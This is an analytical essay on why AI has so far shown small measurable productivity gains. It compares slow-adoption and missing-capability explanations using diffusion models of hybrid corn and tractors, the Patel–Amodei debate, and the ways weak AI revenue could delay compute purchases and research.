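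A count of releases may understate the gain, because each release may now contain more improvements. But Demirer and colleagues also tracked new products on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply on two of the four, yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to discover them, and there is a limit to how many apps anyone wants.

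App stores don't cover software that companies write for themselves, where the gains could be larger. In McKinsey's survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI. That saves the buyer money but takes a sale from a software company, so the economy gains less than the buyer does.

### From saved time to profit

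*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, covers a wider range of jobs in Denmark. In late 2023 and 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including accounting, teaching and journalism, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. People who used chatbots reported saving about 3 percent of their working time on average. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on pay or hours in any occupation, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1 percent.

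The study would have detected higher pay if employers had passed the full 3 percent on to workers, but it could not show whether employers kept the gain as extra output or profit. It also covers the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which could do much less on their own than the coding agents of 2026.

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives directly about AI's effects on their firms. More than 80 percent of firms reported no effect on either employment or productivity, though the survey mostly covered models older than the latest coding agents. The executives still predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent and reduce employment by 0.7 percent.

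Firms in a newer British survey reported a small gain. In November 2026 the Bank of England said that firms on its panel thought AI had raised their productivity by about 0.5 percent over three years, according to the Vietnamese business site CafeF's *Ngân hàng Trung ương Anh dội "gáo nước lạnh" vào cơn sốt* (2026). The bank put this at 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year since the start of 2024. The period includes the coding agents of 2026 but also two years of weaker models. These figures are executives' estimates, and a change of half a percent is hard to detect in a business whose sales vary by much more every year.

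The same firms expected AI to add about 0.9 points a year over the next three years, at least four times as much as before. Stronger models make some increase plausible, but companies have overestimated the effects of AI before. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later, about half that share reported that it had done so.

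In McKinsey's surveys, the share of respondents who credited AI with any contribution to operating profit stayed at about 37 percent over a year. Only about 6 percent said that AI accounted for at least 5 percent of operating profit and called its effect significant. Yet over the same year, the share of respondents at large companies who said they were scaling up AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves, rose from 27 to 40 percent. Of the respondents who used AI at work, 80 percent said it had made them more productive.

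Both answers can be true, because saved time doesn't automatically cut costs and competition can force firms to pass the gain on to customers. Running AI also costs money, and about a fifth of respondents said this had limited their organisation's use of it. But most executives report no change in productivity itself, which competition can't explain. The likelier explanations are that the gains are too small to notice, that they haven't yet spread beyond a few tasks, or that the cost of reorganising has offset them, as the J-curve predicts.

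Tinkoff and colleagues found that the most successful companies were more likely to have redesigned their work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines. The same pattern appeared when companies adopted computers, though good management could again explain both the redesign and the success. McKinsey also sells advice on such redesigns, so it has a commercial interest in this finding.

The European Investment Bank found that adopting AI raised labour productivity, more clearly in medium-sized and large firms, according to *Uspeh umetne inteligence še ni uspeh gospodarstva* in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Part of the improvement was linked to additional investment, so a small firm that buys only an AI subscription may gain less.

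Companies have kept buying AI despite weak results. CafeF also reports a Gartner study in which only 3 percent of organisations had exceeded their targets for saving money through higher productivity. That figure leaves out organisations that merely met their targets, so it may understate the results. The study also found that 38 percent had overspent their AI budgets, yet 85 percent planned to spend more in 2027. Firms similarly kept buying computers in the 1980s despite weak results.

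### National productivity

American output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). One quarter is a poor guide, because the figure scales up three months of change to a full year. Output per hour rose 2.1 percent over the previous 12 months. Since the end of 2019, growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019.

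Businesses kept much of the latest increase. Real hourly pay rose by 1.0 percent over the 12 months, and labour's share of output fell to 53 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That share was falling long before generative AI, so the latest low does not show that AI is responsible.

Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that the gains from AI had become visible. He estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, and pointed out that the economy was growing well while adding few jobs. Output grew at an annualised rate of 4.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025, and employers added only 584,000 jobs over the full year, down from 2 million in 2024, according to The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026). If firms were producing more with little hiring, AI might be doing some of the work.

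The weak hiring has other explanations. The same article reports economists' view that the government's trade and immigration policies had reduced both the demand for workers and the supply. Brynjolfsson's estimate now looks somewhat high, because revised official figures put growth at 2.3 percent in 2025, after 3.2 percent in 2024, according to the Polish newspaper Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*.

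The timing makes it hard to credit AI with most of the recent improvement in productivity. Under the old Census question, fewer than 6 percent of firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2024. That share rose by about two-thirds over the next 12 months, yet productivity grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that AI's effect on national productivity still appears small and that the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI spread. But they think large and lasting effects are likely in the future.

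Federal Reserve research attributes much of the rise in output per hour to higher investment and heavier use of equipment and labour, according to International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026). If owners of capital receive a third of income and capital per hour worked grows by 3 percent, investment alone adds about one percentage point to growth in output per hour. Running existing machines for longer can also raise output per hour for a while, and the gain counts as total factor productivity unless economists adjust for it.

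Building AI and using it can both raise growth and productivity figures, so a rise in those figures does not by itself show that firms gain from using AI. A new data centre adds to the nation's capital even if its customers gain nothing yet. A Reuters article carried by The Business Times said that AI had probably helped productivity in 2025, but it credited the boom in AI spending rather than greater efficiency at ordinary firms. The Bank of England estimated that new AI-related activity might account for nearly a fifth of Britain's economic growth since the start of 2026, but that most of this came from developing and installing AI rather than using it.

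National statistics would probably miss gains as small as those that firms report. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. If every developer released 30 percent more software and all of it was as valuable as before, GDP would rise by 0.6 percent. Spread over three years, that is 0.2 percentage points a year, similar to the upper end of the British executives' estimate. By comparison, American productivity growth changed by 1.5 points between the second and third quarters of 2026. A much larger effect is harder to reconcile with the data, because if AI were already adding two points a year, there would be almost no productivity growth from all other sources.

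## Slow adoption or missing capability

Most executives say AI has changed little at their firms. Either the firms are slow to use systems that could already help them a great deal, or the systems are not good enough. If firms are slow, even a much better system may take years to make money, but if the systems are inadequate, their poor returns are weak evidence of what a better one would earn. The speed of adoption alone can't show which explanation is right, because both predict much the same adoption curve.

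### One curve, two explanations

The use of a new technology usually grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, so a graph of it looks like an S. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted such curves to the spread of higher-yielding hybrid seed among American farmers. If *s* is the share of eventual users who have already adopted, the curve follows the logistic equation:

d*s*/d*t* = *bs*(1 − *s*), which gives *s* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*b*(*t* − *m*)</sup>)

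Here *t* is time in years, *m* is the date when half have adopted, and *b* sets the speed. When *b* is 1, the share rises from 12 to 88 percent in four years.

The contagion model explains this equation by supposing that non-users learn from users, much as people catch a disease. The number of new users depends on how often non-users (1 − *s*) meet users (*s*). Growth is slow at the start because there are few users to learn from, and slow at the end because few non-users remain. Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, tested a model of imitation between firms on 12 innovations in four industries. Griliches used the same curve mainly to describe the data, and later acknowledged that he had taken the passage of time as given.

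In the threshold model, each firm already knows what the technology is worth and adopts it once the benefit exceeds its own cost. Cabral's *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe* traces this approach to a 1969 paper by Paul David, which derived the S-curve from differences among adopters. Paul Geroski's survey, *Models of Technology Diffusion*, treats the threshold model as the leading alternative to contagion.

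Suppose 100 firms have adoption costs spread evenly from 1 to 100, and the benefit of adopting starts at zero and rises by 20 a year as the technology improves. Twenty firms adopt each year, so full adoption takes five years, even though no firm is ignorant, badly managed or held up by a regulator. A firm with a cost of 90 waits four and a half years because adopting after one year would mean spending 90 to gain 20.

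Adoption rises in a straight line if firms' costs are spread evenly, and in an S-curve if most firms' costs lie near the middle. The table compares both cases with a contagion model in which *b* is 1.7 and half the firms have adopted after two and a half years. For the S-curve, the costs follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20.

| End of year | Threshold model, even costs | Threshold model, bunched costs | Contagion model |
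|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 40% | 31% | 30% |
| 3 | 60% | 69% | 70% |
| 4 | 80% | 93% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The last two columns would be indistinguishable in real data unless the technology stopped improving. If it stopped improving after the second year, adoption would stay at 31 percent in the threshold model with bunched costs but still reach 99 percent in the contagion model.

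Both slow adoption and missing capability delayed the spread of hybrid corn. Iowa and northern Illinois had planted 10 percent of their corn with hybrid seed by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia took until after 1948. Southern farmers adopted it later mostly because they lacked hybrids that worked on their land. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each area, and Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, found that good ones reached the South only in the mid-1940s. Across the country, the order in which areas reached 10 percent closely matched the order in which hybrids began to do clearly better than ordinary corn in local tests.

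Once good seed was available, profit explained much of the difference in how fast farmers adopted it. Hybrids raised yields by 15 to 20 percent almost everywhere, which meant at least 7.5 extra bushels on an acre that had produced 50 but at most four on an acre that had produced 20. Farmers with better land switched faster. Yet even in Iowa, almost all farmers doubted the seed enough to try it on a small part of their land first, so they needed time to learn even when the product was ready.

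### Tractors

The farm tractor was long a standard example of farmers adopting a technology too slowly. Adjusted for inflation, tractors cost about the same in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, but most farmers didn't buy one until the later period. The historian Sally Clarke estimated that in 1929, for every Corn Belt farmer who had a tractor, another should have bought one but hadn't.

*Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) models how fast tractors would have spread with no barriers to adoption. Farmers in the model can rent any machine, animal or worker, and they always choose the most profitable combination. Given actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960, the model produces an S-curve close to the actual spread of tractors.

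Changes in tractor quality and farm wages account for most of the timing of tractor adoption. By the researchers' index, the quality of the average new tractor more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, so farmers got a much better machine at a steady price. Farm wages were flat until about 1930, fell by half in the next four years, and doubled during the 1940s. The doubling made horses much more expensive to use, because they needed more labour than tractors. The model predicts about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s if wages are held at their 1910 level, and a severe shortfall if quality is held there instead. Horse prices made hardly any difference.

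The model matches history partly because Manuelli and Seshadri chose its settings to fit the number of tractors in 1910 and 1960, so only the years in between test it. They also adjusted farm productivity to make total output correct, and smoothed prices over five years, partly to stand in for the costs of switching to tractors. Their result shows that a technology can spread slowly without friction, but it doesn't prove that every farmer in 1929 had made the right choice.

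The same reasoning applies to AI in two ways. A firm that ignored the models of 2023 and bought those of 2026 may have acted sensibly both times, because they were very different products. The spread of AI also depends on workers' pay, because employers can use AI instead of workers. If AI lowered clerks' wages, as the Depression lowered farm wages, employers would have less reason to replace the clerks who remained.

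The threshold model can still account for slow organisations. A firm's adoption cost includes retraining staff and redesigning work, the obstacles people usually mean by "slow adoption". Better AI can get a firm over its threshold by being more useful or by requiring less retraining and redesign.

### Limits outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor think most of what slows AI adoption lies outside the technology. They argue that safety concerns alone can delay dangerous uses by decades. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, for example to assess criminals or detect child abuse. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. But newer methods may have predicted such events hardly better than simple ones, in which case the organisations had little to gain from switching.

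Another of their examples is a tool made by the health software company Epic to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already suspected. This shows why hospitals should test AI slowly and carefully, but the tool failed because it couldn't detect sepsis reliably, so a hospital that refused to use it would have judged its capability correctly.

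The other limits they describe apply even when mistakes do little harm. People take time to change their habits and to learn what a tool gets wrong. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so a developer can't simply train a model on it. AI may have to learn by trial and error in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation, while privacy rules keep organisations from learning from each other's data. Hybrid corn had a similar problem because each region needed its own seed.

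In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor hold that many of these limits would remain even if AI could improve itself. This is convincing for limits that don't depend on the user's ability. Even a brilliant scientist has to wait to see whether a drug causes cancer after ten years. It's less convincing for unwritten knowledge, which people manage to learn. A new employee learns how an office works by asking questions, making small mistakes and watching colleagues. An AI that could learn this way would still need time in each office, but perhaps only weeks or months. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a single breakthrough will provide this ability for every kind of work, so their forecast of decades is partly a forecast about AI methods.

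### The comparison with hiring

Dwarkesh Patel (2025) takes the opposite view in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he calls the slow-diffusion explanation "cope", a comforting excuse for models that can't do the work. He cites the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled immigrants fit into the economy at once if new technologies take so long. AI as capable as those immigrants could fit in the same way.

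Patel adds that AI should be easier to bring into a company than a new employee. It could read the company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learned with every other copy. Hiring people is also risky because employers can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones, whereas a firm that has found one good AI worker can run more copies of it. Firms hire people all the time despite these difficulties, so Patel argues that if AI could do the same work, firms would already be spending trillions of dollars a year on it.

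The comparison with a remote employee is strong because a firm could use such an AI without reorganising first. Factories had to change their buildings to get the most from electric motors, which did not do workers' jobs. An AI that could do everything a remote employee does could take over that employee's email account and tasks, and report to the same manager. The firm might gain more by redesigning its work later, but it could save money from the first month.

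Even so, hiring is not as easy as Byrnes suggests. A surgeon who moves to the United States usually has to repeat years of hospital training before she can practise. Some work legally requires a human, however able the AI is. Few firms let a new employee read every file, since some files cover salaries and legal disputes, and firms have the same reasons to restrict an AI. Copies of an AI also share its faults. A few of 500 new employees may misread a certain kind of contract, but if an AI misreads it, all 500 copies will.

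Firms may also prefer not to lay people off. Suppose a fifth of a firm's human staff leave each year, and the firm uses AI to replace only those who leave. After five years, AI would do 67 percent of the jobs. Human-level AI could therefore take several years to spread through willing firms, which is still much faster than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

The larger weakness is that Patel's argument concerns AI that can replace a whole employee, which no developer sells yet. A system that can do only part of a job needs someone to divide up the work, check the results and handle the rest. The less an AI can do alone, the more a firm must reorganise to benefit from it. Missing capability therefore causes some of today's slow adoption, and that part should shrink as models improve. But a firm that could profit from today's models by reorganising, and doesn't, is still slow, and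 the argument doesn't show that such firms are rare.

### The gap between revenue and wages

As evidence that the models are weak, Patel says AI developers' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", or 10,000 times too small. His essay compares that revenue with the pay of the world's knowledge workers, which he puts at tens of trillions of dollars a year. In his later interview with Amodei, he put all human wages at more than $50 trillion, without giving a source.

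Even the larger total doesn't support a factor of 10,000. At the end of 2025, the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic totaled nearly $30 billion a year, and fifty trillion dollars is about 1,700 times that. By November 2026 their combined run rate had reached about $131 billion, and the factor had fallen to about 380. Patel had expected revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030, so sales have also grown faster than his forecast seems to imply.

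Comparing AI revenue with wages can understate how much work AI does, because AI can do work for much less than a person's pay. At the software company described earlier, an extra set of code changes cost about $61 in AI fees, compared with an assumed $500 in salary. If that ratio held everywhere, $131 billion of revenue would correspond to about $1.1 trillion of human work, which is still only about 2 percent of $50 trillion.

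The gap shows that AI does a small part of the world's paid work, but not why. Patel writes that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. Since it has not, he concludes that jobs require more than he realised. This is reasonable, but the argument becomes circular if low revenue is always taken as evidence of missing capability, because slow adoption would also keep revenue low. Researchers therefore have to measure what AI can do in realistic work separately from how much firms spend on it.

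### Two fast exponentials

Dario Amodei, whose company sells to many of the firms in question, takes a position between the other two. He told Patel that AI ability is growing exponentially and that its spread through the economy follows, also at a fast exponential rate. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology but "not infinitely fast".

Amodei's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. An individual developer can install it and start using it immediately. In a large company, lawyers have to approve the contract, and the security and compliance teams have to check the product. Executives have to be persuaded that it is worth, say, $50 million, then explain it to managers two levels below, who have to introduce it to 3,000 developers. Someone may also have to change access permissions or rewrite an old program that checks new code. The model can do the rewriting,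 but a person has to think of asking it. As a result, Amodei said, start-ups adopt a new product many months before a large food distributor does.

Amodei offers Anthropic's roughly tenfold annual growth as evidence of fast diffusion. Growth alone, however, doesn't reveal how long the delay is. If the sales that AI could support without any delay also grow tenfold a year, and actual sales follow *L* years behind, then

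actual sales = potential sales × 10<sup>−*L*</sup>.

Actual sales grow tenfold a year whether the delay is one month or five years, so their growth rate doesn't show how long the delay is. The comparison between start-ups and large firms is better evidence, because both can buy the same tool for the same kind of work. But that comparison comes from a seller, which has an incentive to blame its customers' procedures rather than its product.

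The formula also shows that a delay of months explains little of the gap between $30 billion and $50 trillion. A six-month delay leaves actual sales at 32 percent of their potential, and a one-year delay leaves them at 10 percent. To explain the whole gap, the delay would have to be more than three years, and the models of late 2025 would have to have been capable of all the world's paid work. Amodei doesn't believe they were. He told Patel that his "country of geniuses in a data center" did not exist yet, although he guessed it was only one to three years away. He said one obstacle to wider deployment was that models did not yet use computers reliably enough. On one test of that skill, scores had risen from about 15 percent to 65–70 percent in 15 months.

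By the end of their discussion, Patel had accepted that diffusion might cause a slight slowdown, and Amodei had accepted that today's models lack important abilities. They still differ over what would happen once models have those abilities. Amodei thinks that even his country of geniuses would only multiply sales by three to ten each year, bringing in trillions of dollars within a year or two, or five at the most. From a run rate of $131 billion, sales would reach $5 trillion in 1.6 years if they grew tenfold a year, and in 3.3 years if they grew threefold. Amodei acknowledges that no company of that size has grown so fast. But legal reviews and the need to persuade people inside companies seem unlikely, on their own, to delay such revenue by decades.

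The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with both of them. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), he calls diffusion a huge barrier, because even expert users miss much of what models can do for them and most people barely try. If models stopped improving and people had ten years to adapt, he would expect existing models to automate most tasks in digital office jobs. He also thinks Amodei predicts far too little economic change given the abilities Amodei expects AI to have. That objection is strongest for work that AI can do entirely on computers. In medicine or construction, physical work and legal approval could slow the change however capable the AI was.

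### Why results differ, and why coding came first

Firms with the same model can get very different results because they have different work for it. Yields affected the spread of hybrid corn in the same way, because the same percentage improvement was worth more on better land. A bank with thousands of similar letters to answer may gain more from AI than an architect with ten unusual buildings to design, even if both use it equally well. A difference in results between firms is therefore evidence of slow adoption only if their work is similar.

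Firms may also differ in how much they have written down. Patel suggested to Amodei that AI improved quickly at coding because a program's existing code serves as a memory outside the model. A new programmer might need six months to understand that code, but a model can read much of it at once. Patel's video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like, and nobody has recorded most of it. Amodei was more optimistic, concluding that a model doesn't need to learn on the job if it can read the necessary knowledge. Mowshowitz adds that people could write down such knowledge in other kinds of work too. If they are right, a firm with good records should benefit from AI sooner than a similar firm that relies on its employees' memories.

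Some knowledge is too specific to one workplace to be worth training a model on separately. Patel describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn this with training. Patel argues that slides vary between laboratories and the task is a small part of the biologist's day, so training a model for each such task would cost more than it saved. A person learns the task from a few corrections. Patel thinks current models lack this ability, and he expects them to take another five to ten years to match humans at it.

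Patel's business is some evidence for his view. He has tried for years to build AI tools for tasks that need only text, such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. He is very interested in AI and has no large legal department to persuade, yet he still hires people, because the models' work is perhaps a seven out of ten and doesn't improve with feedback as an employee's would. Mowshowitz suspects that Patel hasn't tried many of the available methods. He thinks AI could do most of the job if it got six months of the attention a new editor gets, but neither of them has run that comparison.

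Automatic tests make a model's work easy to check, and they also give AI companies a clear signal for training. Developers are used to trying new tools, and Anthropic's own staff used Claude Code before the company sold it. AI succeeded in coding first both because the models were best at it and because coding was the easiest place to adopt them, so its success there fits all three positions.

Tractors had a similarly uneven start. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, separates the number of farms that used tractors from the number of jobs tractors could do, because early models were suited to far fewer jobs than later ones. Overall use could therefore be low even if farmers quickly adopted tractors for the jobs where they worked. Likewise, AI's small share of all paid work is little evidence of how quickly firms adopt it where it works well.

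### What would separate the views

Mowshowitz's imagined pause in AI development is the same test that distinguishes the contagion model from the threshold model. The table lists three more tests that don't require a pause.

| Event | If missing capability is the main obstacle | If slow adoption is the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Models stop improving for several years | Use soon levels off | Use keeps growing |
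| A much better model comes out | Use jumps at most firms with access | Use jumps only at firms that have already changed how they work |
| A start-up organises its work around AI from the beginning | It needs nearly as many people as its older rivals | It needs far fewer people |
| Staff get months of training with the same model | Results barely improve | Results improve a lot |

The evidence on these points is thin and mixed. OpenAI's sales stopped growing for two months in autumn 2026 after a disappointing release. This fits the missing-capability explanation, but customers could have been moving to competitors, so sales across the whole industry would be a better measure. At the software company, AI use rose so steadily that researchers could not pick out the effect of any new model. That suggests the developers were still learning to use the models they had, although frequent small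 improvements to the models could have had the same result.

The British civil service gave staff an AI assistant inside programs they already used, but staff in one department averaged barely one action a day. Legal delays could not explain such low use, because the assistant had already been bought and approved. Staff might not have learned when to use it, or it might have been no help with most of their work.

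A randomised trial could test whether missing capability or slow adoption is limiting the gains from AI. Researchers could randomly assign similar offices to use an older or a newer model, with or without six months of help in redesigning work. If the newer model raised output without help, missing capability would have been holding the offices back. If help raised output with the older model, slow adoption would have been holding them back. The newer model and the help might also achieve little separately but a lot together, as electric motors and new factory layouts did, in which case neither missing capability nor slow adoption alone would explain the lack of gains.

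## Whether slow revenue slows research

If customers take years to pay for better AI, developers may have less money to build the next system. The shortfall would mainly limit spending on compute, which developers order long before they use it. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Dario Amodei said it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data centre. A developer deciding in 2026 how much compute it can afford for 2028 therefore has to guess what its customers will be paying by then.

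### Ordering compute before the customers arrive

Amodei illustrated the risk with Anthropic's growth. Its annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing roughly tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027, so the company might order $1 trillion of compute a year to match. The contracts would last about five years and cost $5 trillion in total. Amodei said that nothing could save the company from bankruptcy if revenue then came to only $800 billion a year.

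Revenue of $800 billion would be a near miss. Small errors in the growth rate lead to much larger shortfalls.

| Growth in revenue from the start of 2026 | Run rate at the end of 2027 | Yearly shortfall if compute costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold, then tenfold again | $1,000 billion | none |
| Tenfold, then eightfold | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Fivefold in both years | $250 billion | $750 billion |
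| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Tech Portal. That would cover the smallest of these shortfalls for about eight months. The company could try to rent out its spare compute, but if AI was selling slowly everywhere, its rivals would be trying to rent out theirs too.

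Ordering too little compute costs a company less than ordering too much. Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion by November 2026, close to the tenfold path, and the company didn't have enough compute to meet demand. It lost some sales and paid high prices for extra compute, but it stayed in business.

Because of this imbalance, a developer may spend cautiously even if it has no doubts about the technology. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer is certain its next model will work, but first-year demand could be $600 billion or $200 billion. Each dollar of compute can support two dollars of sales. If the developer buys $300 billion of compute, it makes $300 billion if demand is high and loses $100 billion if it is low. If it buys $100 billion, it makes $100 billion either way.

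With an 80 percent chance of a fast market, the larger order earns $220 billion on average. But if a loss of $100 billion would bankrupt the developer, the larger order gives the developer a 20 percent chance of losing all its later profits. If those profits are worth more than $600 billion, the smaller order is better. The developer then buys a third of the compute it would have bought if it were sure of its customers.

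Patel objected that a developer with a "country of geniuses" in its data centre wouldn't need to wait for customers. If banks and drug companies were slow to use the AIs, the AIs could start their own companies or work on better AI. Patel said he would "happily buy $5 trillion worth of compute" to run them, and that Amodei's caution would suit someone who expected AI to take another ten years to produce trillions of dollars of value. Amodei replied that nobody could supply unlimited compute, that spending $1 trillion a year instead of $300 billion would bring only some extra gain, and that the developer would still have to pay for the compute if the geniuses arrived a year late.

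Patel is right that slow customers need not limit how much such a system could earn. But a new drug company has no sales until its trials end, and a better model earns nothing until somebody uses it. Someone has to pay for the compute in the meantime, and investors may find it hard to check a developer's claim that the system is nearly ready.

### Training and serving use the same chips

Fast sales can reduce research immediately, while slow sales don't, because research and customers compete for the same compute. Amodei gave a simplified example of a company that has bought $100 billion of compute for the year and plans to split it evenly between research and customers. Each dollar of compute it uses for customers brings in $3. The table adds a weak and a strong year to his example, in billions of dollars.

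| Demand from customers | Compute for customers | Compute left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 70 | −10 |
| 150 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 225 | 75 | 25 | 125 |

In the weak year the company loses money but has more compute for research than it planned. Its research suffers later because it orders less compute for the following years. In the strong year it makes a large profit but has only half the research compute it wanted until new data centres open.

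Anthropic seems to have avoided this squeeze in early 2026. Tom's Hardware calculated in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that serving customers took at most 27 percent of the company's computing costs in the first half of the year, down from 44 percent a year earlier, although revenue had grown 14-fold. Training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent, and spending on them rose about fivefold, to $5.9 billion. Anthropic kept this compute for itself while customers wanted more than it could supply, so it apparently valued the next model more than some of the sales it could have made.

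### How long the delay would be

Amodei estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, and that this amount was about tripling each year. Suppose a developer spends $30 billion a year on compute and needs to spend $1 trillion a year to build a much more capable system. If its spending triples each year, it reaches that budget in 3.2 years. If disappointing sales mean its spending only doubles each year, it takes 5.1 years, which is 1.9 years longer.

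Better algorithms also drive progress, because they achieve the same result with less compute. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. That is nearly a threefold improvement each year, though the estimate was uncertain. "Effective compute" combines the two by multiplying the amount of compute by the gain in efficiency. If compute grows by a factor *c* each year and algorithms improve by a factor *a*, the number of years needed to multiply effective compute by *F* is

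*T* = log *F* / log(*ca*).

The table gives the time for a thousandfold rise.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Years to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | none | 6.3 |
| Twofold | none | 10.0 |
| Threefold | Threefold | 3.1 |
| Twofold | Threefold | 3.9 |
| Twofold | Twofold | 5.0 |

Without better algorithms, slower growth in compute delays the thousandfold rise by 3.7 years. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the delay is only about 0.7 years. At that rate of improvement, the slower path takes 23 percent longer to reach any target, so a system ten years away on the faster path would take a little over 12 years.

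On the same assumptions, the difference between the $300 billion and $1 trillion budgets that Amodei and Patel discussed amounts to six or seven months of progress. That might be a decisive lead over a rival, but it would barely change when the world got transformative AI.

The weakest assumption is that algorithms would improve just as quickly with less compute. Researchers test new methods by training models with them, and some methods help only in large models. If algorithmic progress also slowed to twofold a year, the delay would be 1.8 years. But a shortage of compute can push researchers to find more efficient methods, as American limits on chip exports seem to have done at some Chinese companies.

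The calculation also assumes that the price of compute stays constant and that lack of money limits its growth. If Amodei's trend continued, the industry would be building about 300 gigawatts in 2029, more than half of average US electricity use. If chip factories and power stations can't keep up, compute will grow more slowly however well AI sells, and weak revenue may cause little extra delay. No one knows how much effective compute transformative AI would need, or whether more compute and better versions of present methods would be enough.

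### Who can pay without AI revenue

A developer with disappointing sales can keep expanding if someone else pays. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, compared Anthropic's plans with the much larger sums big technology companies planned to invest in 2026: $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Google's parent Alphabet, and up to $135 billion at Meta. By July Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion, Fortune reported. These companies earn enough from shopping, advertising and other businesses that they could pay for AI research for years without selling much AI.

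Even they have begun to need outside money. By October 2026 Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion from shareholders, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). SpaceX, which also develops AI, had agreed to a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease chips and servers.

Suppliers have a special reason to invest in developers, because developers can spend the money on the suppliers' own products. When Anthropic listed its shares, seven companies that make chips or sell computing (AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought another $26 billion of them privately. Suppose a chipmaker keeps half of each sale as profit and invests $1 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker gets $1 billion of shares for a net cost of $500 million. But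 developers can't rely on this money in a slump, because a chipmaker would have less to invest when its own sales fell.

Shareholders may wait years for revenue if they expect it to be very large. Lenders are less patient because they collect the same interest whether a developer does fairly well or transforms the economy. Slow revenue should therefore make borrowing difficult before it stops a developer from selling shares. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's debt is rated one notch below investment grade, which many cautious lenders require. Amodei told CNBC that he hoped to reach investment grade and borrow more in future.

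So far Anthropic has depended less on investors than its fundraising suggests. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion but still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had used only about $9.4 billion more than it took in from customers and other sources, compared with revenue of $21.3 billion since the start of 2023. The unspent money still helps research, because a supplier is more willing to sign a ten-year contract with a customer that can pay.

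Governments can pay for research that never earns anything. At the height of the Apollo programme in 1966, NASA spent about 0.7 percent of American GDP. The same share today would be about $210 billion a year, several times what Anthropic now spends on computing. Spending $1 trillion a year would take more than 3 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on its armed forces. A government might spend that much if it feared a rival's AI, but none has yet come close. China's largest state fund for the chip industry, set up in 2024, had about $47 billion to invest over several years.

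### Fixed bills and uncertain customers

Anthropic has promised its suppliers far more money than its customers have promised to pay it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. About 80 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who paid by usage. At the end of June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic had promised to buy at least $265.6 billion of computing and other supplies, up from about $55 billion six months earlier.

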